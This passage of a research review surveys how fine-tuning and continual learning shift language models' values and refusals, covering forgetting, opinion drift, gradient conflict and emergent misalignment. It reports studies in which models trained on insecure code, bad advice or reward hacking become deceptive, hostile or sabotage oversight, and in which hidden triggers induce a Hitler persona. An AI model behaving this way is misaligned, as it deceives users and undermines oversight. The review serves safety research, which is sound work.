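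Unlike existing models, the original model had memory layers from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to models that are already pretrained. It reports that the modified models learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning on the same questions badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

The choice of background text would matter a great deal for values. If a model used certain slots only when someone asked for help with a crime, those slots would rarely appear in a sample of ordinary web pages, and the formula would treat them as free. A developer could add such conversations to the background sample, but only if they anticipated the need for them.

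*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough redesign. In an ordinary model, the attention mechanism responds to every new token, the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training, and no part updates at an intermediate rate.

Their alternative is a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. The fastest blocks adapt quickly to new material but soon lose it, while the slowest change rarely and keep information longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still contain it, so the model can partly recover what it forgot. The researchers combined this memory with a component that learns how to update itself, and called the result Hope. They report promising results on tasks that include learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents.

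A network like this could approximate the structure that Chan took from Quine, with fundamental values at the centre and easily revised beliefs at the edge. But slow change only delays the effect of steady pressure. If a model were rewarded for overcharging every day for a year, the slow blocks would eventually learn to overcharge too, unless something besides their speed protected them.

### Erased or out of reach

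A falling test score doesn't show whether a network has lost its knowledge or can no longer access it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to tell which had happened.

Researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained a new network on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 unfamiliar people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. This was suspiciously fast, given that the network had learned those facts over 80,000 steps.

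The researchers then tried to recover the lost knowledge by briefly retraining the network on half of the original questions and testing it on the other half. The halves didn't overlap, so the retraining could not supply the missing answers, and a network that had truly lost them would have scored close to zero. The network recovered nearly all of its accuracy when retrained this way after the first 150 steps of the new task, and it still recovered 96% when retrained at the end.

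So most of the facts were still in the weights, but the network had stopped using them to answer questions. The early training steps mostly undid what it had learned about how to answer, and the later ones moved the weights in largely different directions. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that traces of a fact often remained in a language model after it could no longer state the fact. Zheng and colleagues report that ten examples were enough to restore a model's refusals after other training had removed them.

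Much of the change was in the network's lowest layers, the ones closest to the input. Freezing them raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that used no old data reached 22% at most. The network still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though it had nearly all the answers. Replaying a fifth of the old data kept the two tasks compatible.

The experiment also made recovery unusually easy, because the facts about the new people didn't conflict with the facts about the original ones. In terms of the two-weight network, the new facts left plenty of spare directions. If the researchers had given the original people new employers, the old employers might have been much harder to recover, though in that case a developer would usually want the model to stop giving the old answers.

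When lost knowledge is recoverable, developers can restore it with much less training than starting over would take. Until they do, the loss still affects users. For example, a medical assistant that has stopped checking for drug interactions puts patients at risk, even if ten examples would restore the check.

### When the facts themselves change

Some of a model's old answers ought to change, but tests of forgetting usually treat any change as damage. A model that protected all its old answers would also keep the ones that should change, a failure that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls "catastrophic memorizing." The paper compares eight ways to update the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3.

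The researchers first ran a conventional test, in which the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. Only self-distillation left all three final scores at or above their starting levels. Methods that rewrote the model's instructions instead of its weights produced quick gains, but most of those gains disappeared when the subject changed.

The results were very different for facts that had changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected statements that had changed between consecutive copies, as well as statements that had not. A good method would teach the model the changes while preserving its knowledge of the stable facts. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the correct one.

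Self-distillation struggled to learn the changes, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. One of the methods that rewrote the instructions did best on the changes, but it scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning was the only method of changing the weights that didn't improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other. But its average gain was only 1.6 points out of 100, which fits the point that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

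The benchmark altered Shenfeld and colleagues' method, so these results don't refute their findings. It used the previous version of the model as the teacher, without giving it an expert's answer or a source text. That teacher still had the old facts, so training on its outputs pulled the student back towards them. The original method would have given the teacher the new article, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested it only on events that were new to the model. The Wikipedia test also included some trivial or noisy changes, so the low scores may understate what the methods can do.

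A third test involved gradual change. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation again did well, raising accuracy on later years from roughly 50% to about 62%. Reinforcement learning got worse because share prices gave it an unreliable reward.

The researchers also gave the model tasks in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a label in an email program, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before training, the model never completed more than one step. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step tasks but only 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

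No method did well on everything. This seems to be a fairly general problem, because staying close to the old model helps when the old answers are still right and hurts when they aren't. A developer could combine methods, but would still need a way to identify which beliefs are out of date, and none of these methods can do that reliably.

### Scale, long streams and values

The main experiments used models with between 1.3 and 14 billion weights, far smaller than the 397-billion-weight model that learned about Ed Sheeran's gold medal. The streams of new material were also short. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills in sequence, Lin and colleagues taught a thousand facts, and the Wikipedia test covered only a few months of changes. By comparison, Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow more than 1,700 updates a year. Under self-distillation, training on chemistry lowered the model's average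 score on older tests by about 1.5%. If every update lowered the score by the same percentage, the model would lose more than half of it after fifty updates. The losses might well level off instead. The three-skill experiment showed no sign of them building up, but three updates are too few to settle the question.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns values, because the experiments mostly tested common sense, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. A model could keep all of these abilities and still become more willing to deceive its users. TruthfulQA comes closest to a test of values. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions lowered the score by 11 points, which is worrying because the training data had nothing to do with the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers. Self-distillation prevented most of that drop. But TruthfulQA measures whether a model's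 answers are true, so the score can fall because the model has forgotten facts or misreads more questions, even if it is no less honest.

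## Whether training on facts and tasks moves a model's values

Other studies test a model's values before and after it learns ordinary material, such as maths problems, contracts and programming exercises. Some record the positions a model takes on contested subjects like immigration, while others count how often it refuses harmful requests. Both kinds find that values can change even when the training data seems unrelated to them, but the evidence about refusals is much stronger.

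### Values after lessons in maths, medicine and law

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models of different sizes on maths, medicine and law datasets. They scored each model's values on four axes, some of which sociologists use to compare countries. The axes ran from tradition and authority to reason and individual choice; from physical and economic security to tolerance and self-expression; from the group to the individual; and from traditional to progressive roles for men and women.

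The test had 60 questions, each with a fixed reference answer. A model answered every question 20 times, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference on axes such as individualism. The model's score on an axis was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated its answer higher than the reference. Suppose one question asks whether a daughter should move home to care for her father. If GPT-4o judges the model's answer more individualistic than the reference in 8 of 20 attempts before training and in 13 afterwards, the model's individualism score on that question rises from 0.40 to 0.65.

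The researchers report that the models' values shifted sharply, and they attribute the shift to biases hidden in the training data. In a later experiment, they measured total drift as a single number after training on maths problems. It was 0.119 for the 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3 and 0.077 for the 8-billion-weight version. The larger model drifted less even though it learned more. Its score on a separate maths test rose from 52.2% to 57.7%, while the smaller model's rose from 36.5% to 38.1%. The paper gives no formula for combining the four axes into one number, so it is hard to say how much a drift of 0.077 would matter to a user.

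Hidden bias also doesn't explain the maths result well, because algebra problems contain little about gender roles. The model may have forgotten some of its earlier training, and its style may also have changed more than its opinions. GPT-4o had to pick a winner even when neither answer took a side, so if maths training made the model's answers shorter and drier, they might have looked more "secular" without expressing a different view.

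### A frozen model with a rewriter

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose to leave the model's weights alone and adjust the values in its answers with separate components. A detector scores an answer on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. A translator turns an instruction like "make this more cautious" into changes in those scores. A smaller model, the rewriter, then rewrites the answer to fit the new scores. It learns through reinforcement learning with this reward:

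reward = (similarity to the target values + 1) + factual consistency

The similarity is 1 if the rewritten answer has the same balance of values as the target, and lower the more they differ. For factual consistency, another model checks whether the original answer implies the rewritten one and the other way round. The results show how the two aims compete:

| Rewriter | Factual consistency | Similarity to target values |
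|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B, after this training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple instructions | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple instructions | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Gemini came closest to the target values but changed the content much more than GPT-4o mini or the trained rewriter did. The small rewriter learned to preserve facts through training, but its control over values improved only slightly.

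The rewriter's instructions also limit what it can do for a model whose values have gone wrong, because it must keep the original answer's core advice and change only the framing. If the original recommends buying a certain share, the rewritten answer must recommend it too, perhaps as a prudent choice instead of an ambitious one. The rewrite could therefore make a reckless recommendation sound responsible.

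A frozen model also learns nothing, so the researchers tested a variant that trains the original model. They generated training data with many different value profiles, tried a brief update with each, and favoured the profiles that best combined maths accuracy with low drift. Drift was 35% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in the smaller model and 43% lower in the larger one, with almost the same maths scores. But the drift score was part of the reward, so the method may have found data that reduces drift on those 60 questions without protecting values more generally.

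### How ordinary training data sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' opinions throughout post-training. They selected 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. "Should we stop immigration?" calls for a judgement, unlike a question about the current immigration rate. The models wrote five free-form answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

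They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each of the three stances, and measure two things about how it changes:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance after training − probability before

drift time = steps needed to come close to the stance's highest or lowest level ÷ total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval. If a model's support for climate action rose from 0.40 to 0.55 and came close to its peak after 300 of 3,000 steps, the drift magnitude would be 0.15 and the drift time 0.1.

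The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, using examples of instructions and responses from two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of that change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but increased its support for immigration by 0.15.

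The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers on such subjects, and models trained on its conversations picked up the habit. A developer could easily choose WildChat for its realistic conversations and never notice that models also learn a position on immigration from it. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning wouldn't reveal the change either, because the models' scores on them did not fall.

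After this stage, the researchers trained models on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They compared PPO with two newer algorithms, DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from the pairs without a separate model to score answers. They conclude that this preference training rarely changes values much. That fits most of the results, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, which are hardly negligible changes.

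Preference training usually had little effect on the model's opinions because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral and one is clearer, learning to prefer the clearer one does little to change the model's views on abortion. When the researchers made synthetic pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training could change the model's opinions, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. Preference training can therefore leave a model's values stable or change them, depending on how the preferred and rejected answers differ.

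These experiments began with models that had not yet been through post-training, so they are better evidence of how a model forms opinions than of whether it keeps the ones it already has. But they show that a model can pick up opinions from data chosen for another purpose.

### Whether the scores are reliable

A common objection to survey scores is that rewording a question may change a model's answer. A model might support a fuel tax when asked whether polluters should pay but oppose it when asked about the cost of driving to work. Such a model has no stable opinion for training to change, and a shift in its score could result from the wording alone.

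Asking the same questions before and after training removes part of the problem, because any fixed effect of the wording cancels out. What remains is the possibility that training changes how the model reacts to particular wordings. Suppose this adds a random error of 0.2 to each question's score, both before and after training. The typical error in the measured shift is then:

0.2 × √(2 / number of questions)

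With 50 questions on a topic, as in *Value Drifts*, the error from wording is 0.04. The shift of 0.38 towards neutrality is more than nine times as large, so rewording is very unlikely to explain it, but rewording could explain many of the smaller shifts from preference training. If VISA's 60 questions are split evenly, each axis has 15, and the error is about 0.07, close to the larger model's total drift of 0.077. Asking each question 20 times doesn't reduce this error, because the wording stays the same.

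The 0.2 figure is only an illustration, and the real error may be smaller. Researchers could measure it by writing several versions of each question, then compare the spread in answers between versions with the change from training. Until they do, VISA's result is best treated as a warning that maths training might shift a model's social values. The human checks in that study covered the rewriter and its ten values, so they don't show how large the error is on the four survey axes.

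### Refusals after harmless training

Refusals are easier to score, because a model asked to write a fraudulent email usually either writes it or doesn't. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets could weaken a model's refusals even when the user didn't intend this. Later studies have repeatedly found the same effect.

*Unforgotten Safety* includes one of the clearest demonstrations. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, to discourage the model from refusing too much. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on writing Python programs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards, averaged over three sets of requests:

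| Training method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

The last three methods come from research on continual learning. Dark experience replay, the researchers' preferred choice, is a form of rehearsal. It stores some safety examples along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the new model for departing from them:

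loss = loss on the user's task + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²

For the maths task, 250 stored examples were enough. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that seem most important, did much worse. The model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests after the maths training, and in the programming experiment the method cut the coding score from 20.7 to 8.5.

Learning without forgetting stores no safety examples. It only penalises changes in the network's internal activity on the user's own data, such as the maths problems, but it mostly preserved the network's refusals. It also lowered the maths test score by more than four points.

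Protecting a model's refusals may not preserve its judgement about when to refuse. In a further experiment, where a tenth of the users' data was harmful, the researchers also asked the models harmless questions that sounded dangerous. After maths training with dark experience replay, the model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% after learning without forgetting. The replay might have made the model overcautious or preserved caution it already had. Telling which would require its refusal rate on these questions before fine-tuning.

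The researchers had done the model's safety training themselves, with far less effort than a major developer would normally make, so its refusals may have been unusually fragile. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tested models that their developers had safety-trained. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at first answered 1.5% of harmful requests. It answered 14.5% after 20 passes through a set of maths problems, and 45.0% after 20 passes through a set of database queries. In the other study, the figure was 66.0% after only three passes through maths problems. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that better safety training helps but doesn't solve the problem.

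Most of the damage from training on the database queries came early and then slowed down. Llama answered 28.5% of harmful requests after five passes, 36.4% after ten and 45.0% after twenty. A developer who tested the model after five passes would already have seen a serious problem, whereas Springer and colleagues warned that a model might look stable and then deteriorate quickly. This result doesn't refute their theorem, which concerns a minimum amount of damage at the start of training, and a percentage of answered requests can't keep accelerating for ever.

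### Which examples do the damage

Why would a harmless example weaken a refusal? Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered one answer in 2024 with the idea of elasticity. They argue that an aligned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its old length. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise the force towards a dataset as:

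force ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from it

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so the force towards pretrained behaviour should be much stronger. The theory predicts resistance (a pretrained model is hard to align) and rebound (later training easily undoes the alignment). "Force" is a metaphor, since the pretraining text isn't present during fine-tuning.

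Bach and colleagues suspected that some examples cause more rebound than others. They calculated the size of the gradient that each example produces in the aligned model, which is large when the example demands an answer very different from the one the model would give. They then took 15,000 harmless instructions and responses, and trained models on 3,000 of them chosen in different ways. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered:

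| Examples used | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

The examples with the largest gradients were unrelated to danger and were mostly questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks, where the model would normally have written much more. Training on one-word answers about geography could apparently weaken a model's refusals more than training on long explanations.

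The changes in the models' outputs fit the idea of elasticity. Qwen ended up closer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned one when it was trained on the examples with the largest gradients than when it was trained on examples with gradients near the median. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with median ones, while its divergence from the aligned model was 0.25 and 0.17.

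The researchers also trained models on four subjects in a row: general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5 answered 36.7% of harmful requests after training on all the data, 31.1% after training on a random selection, and 10.2% after training on examples with gradients near the median. Random selection is the fairer comparison because it controls for the smaller amount of data. Llama improved less, from 31.9% with random selection to 18.3% with near-median examples, and its results varied widely between stages. Selecting examples by gradient increased the computation needed by about half.

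Training can evidently change a model's values more easily than its abilities, so ordinary test scores would have given a developer little warning. Qwen2.5 answered more than three times as many harmful requests after training on all the data as it did after training on the selected examples, but its scores on one reading test were nearly identical, at 86.4% and 86.3%. Its TruthfulQA scores did differ, at 38.2 and 42.5.

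The selection has a drawback as a method of continual learning, because the examples that produce large gradients are the ones that contradict the model most, and these may include corrections it needs. If a drug that doctors once recommended turns out to be dangerous, the warning could look like a harmful example. Where the short format causes the problem, a developer could instead rewrite the answers in the model's usual style and keep the information. This resembles self-distillation, though these experiments didn't test it.

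### Whether this is ordinary forgetting

Continual-learning methods succeeded in *Unforgotten Safety*, and Zheng and colleagues found that ten examples could restore lost refusals. Both results suggest that the loss of refusals is catastrophic forgetting. If so, training on harmless tasks should push the weights in directions that make the model less safe.

Researchers test whether training on a new task moves a model's values by comparing gradients. At each training step, they calculate one gradient for the new task and another for a set of safety examples, then find the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is positive, a small step that improves the model on the new task also improves it on the safety examples. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the model worse on the safety examples, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on them to a first approximation.

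In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine of 0.02 when the new data was entirely harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Only data that included harmful examples conflicted with safety. This seems to count against the forgetting explanation, which has to account for damage from harmless data.

However, their default task was judging film reviews, the task that damaged refusals least in *Unforgotten Safety*. Maths and programming did far more damage, and *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that the gradients for those subjects mostly conflict with safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also found conflict in a large fraction of training steps, but it studied user-supplied data, which can include harmful examples.

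An average cosine near zero can also miss effects because, as Bach and colleagues point out, almost any two gradients have a cosine near zero in a space with billions of dimensions. They therefore examined only the thousand weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network, and asked whether training pushed those weights back towards their pretrained values. In the last layer of Qwen2.5, the cosine with that direction was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. The difference was even smaller in Llama, and the middle layers of both models showed no effect. These results suggest reversal but are too weak to establish it.

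Measurements of conflict taken while a model is still close to its safe starting point could miss most of the damage to come. In the two-weight network from the discussion of forgetting, the old loss is at a minimum before the network learns the new fact, so the gradient of that loss is zero and there is no conflict to measure. Training on the new fact still raises the old loss from 0 to 1.26. The conflict appears only after the weights have moved, because the old loss curves upwards on both sides of the minimum.

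Where gradients do conflict, a developer can remove the conflicting part of the update:

new task gradient = task gradient − (task gradient · safety gradient / |safety gradient|²) × safety gradient

If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 2), the correction leaves (0, 2), so the task no longer moves the first weight. Yi and colleagues use this correction, and a very similar one called A-GEM also did well in *Unforgotten Safety*. After harmless maths training, the model answered only 0.9% of harmful requests. This is fairly good evidence that harmless tasks sometimes conflict with safety, because the method changes the update only when it finds a conflict.

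In a toy experiment from 2026, an independent researcher trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to perform an ordinary task and to refuse certain inputs, then trained it on an unrelated task. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell below 90% within 20 steps. In three nearly identical runs, the refusals stopped after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. But the network's internal preference for refusing over complying had been declining smoothly in every run, halving every 40 to 150 steps. Testing only the network's behaviour would have missed this decline for much of that time.

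In a control experiment, the new task used an entirely different vocabulary. Refusals then survived in two of three runs for as long as the researcher tracked them, though the internal preference still weakened by about a third. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell as quickly as before, which counts against the theory that unrelated tasks interfere less.

The experiment is mainly useful for suggesting that models should be monitored internally while they learn. It can't show that the same process weakens refusals in a real language model, because its refusals were a single rule in a tiny network and they outlasted the ordinary ability. In Bach and colleagues' much larger models, by contrast, refusals weakened while general abilities hardly changed.

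Forgetting remains the best explanation for most of the loss of refusals after harmless training, since rehearsing a few hundred safety examples largely prevents that loss. Forgetting doesn't explain the shift towards neutrality on immigration, which the models seem to have learned from GPT-3.5's answers. Some narrow datasets can also make a model broadly harmful, through a process different from both of these. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on old customer conversations may need to rehearse its refusals and also check what opinions the conversations contain, because rehearsing refusals won't stop the assistant from learning, for example, that customers over seventy should never buy anything online.

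## How narrow training can change a model's whole character

Training a model on one narrow subject can give it a general tendency that isn't stated anywhere in the training data. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also became hostile and dishonest in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. Forgetting can make a model stop refusing a request, and a model can pick up opinions contained in ordinary training data, but the code examples in this study contained no hostility for the model to copy.

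### What the insecure code taught

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

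The original team also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control's answers were identical to the harmful ones, the model's character seems to have changed because of what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

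Dubiński and colleagues later found that the harmless framing protected models less than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note, and GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

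The measured size of the original effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

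Forgetting is a poor explanation for this. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It had no safety training to forget, yet it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Some forgetting may still contribute, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more.

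Training on bad advice, with no code involved, can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues generated bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and training GPT-4o on each set had this effect. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and people are less likely to notice them.

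### Which models are affected

Replications in 2026 confirm the effect, but their results differ on how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment also fell in GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5.

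Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested smaller models on a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad advice, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible deterioration had occurred:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

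If a model deceived people in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. Their results, averaged over the datasets, were:

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −23.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −11.1 points |
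| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | −14.2 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −12.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 points |

The two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have made their models more resistant. But Qwen3.8 may have changed little because the researchers trained with LoRA, which could change the attention mechanism in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Gemma 4 resisted most kinds of misbehaviour but still became much more deceptive. Ministral changed most, but it also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

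Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights. These results are compatible, because all eight models in the table are below that threshold and gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on insecure code. Other datasets affected them more. Even the insecure code made them more discriminatory, though their answers to those eight questions didn't show it.

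None of these studies tested the newest closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Harmless facts and dishonest shortcuts

Training on harmless data can change a model's apparent identity. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 study of this effect, called "weird generalization". In the study, GPT-4.1 learned obsolete names for American birds and took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open models.

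Dubiński and colleagues repeated a more worrying case from the same 2025 work. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. When a question used the same answer format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Without that format, it behaved normally. A developer who read the examples one at a time would have had little reason to remove any, since many harmless people like Wagner.

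Models can also learn bad habits that their developers reward by mistake. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models became misaligned more broadly after learning to reward hack in the company's training environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simpler, open-source environment.

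Changing the description of the task greatly reduced the effect in both studies. This method, called inoculation prompting, involves telling the model during training that taking the shortcut is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on those exercises, but cheating no longer implies that it is dishonest. The classroom version of the insecure code seems to have worked the same way.

*Shallow Beliefs* also describes a failed attempt to get the same protection from synthetic document fine-tuning. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief, but it apparently didn't use that belief to interpret its own behaviour during later training.

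As a side effect of inoculation, the instructions used in training can later trigger misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under instructions that asked for them. When they put the same instructions before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers, known as on-policy training, also removed the misalignment that similar instructions could trigger in GPT-4.1. On-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a related experiment but not Qwen3 32B.

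Learning to reward hack doesn't always change a model's character in the same way. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned to reward hack when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed it, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other subjects. So little bad data would be hard to keep out of the uncurated deployment data that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns about.

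### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation starts from the many kinds of writer in a model's pretraining data. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises one version, the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues. Combined with Wang and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, it goes like this:

1. During pretraining, a model learns to represent many kinds of speaker, because knowing who is speaking helps it predict the next word.
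2. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the model's usual character, but the others remain available.
3. Fine-tuning on bad answers rewards any change that makes those answers more likely. Shifting towards a malicious or careless character does this for all the examples at once.
4. That character has other traits, so the model's behaviour changes on subjects that the examples never covered.

A simple calculation shows why the framing matters. Suppose the model initially treats its answers as 999 times more likely to come from a careful assistant than a malicious one. If a careful assistant puts an unmentioned flaw into its code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, each flawed example multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 50. After two examples, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of a malicious author. But if the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both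 assistants would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, and it needs many more than two examples, but it may have a similar effect.

The existing character also needs to be easier to learn than a narrow rule about Python, and some evidence suggests it is. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work in which the smallest possible LoRA, which changes a matrix of weights along a single direction, was enough to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in OpenAI's o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is one number per answer, which contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably already represented the character it adopted. Some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

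Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some emphasise the intentions that the data implies, which fits the calculation above, while others emphasise properties of the training process.

### Finding the character inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few features at a time, each corresponding to a direction in the model. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that became most active after training on bad answers. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model misbehaved, and weakened it in the misaligned models to see whether their behavior improved.

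The most influential of the top ten features, named the "toxic persona", was usually active in pretraining documents that quoted morally dubious characters. Several others corresponded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main comparison.

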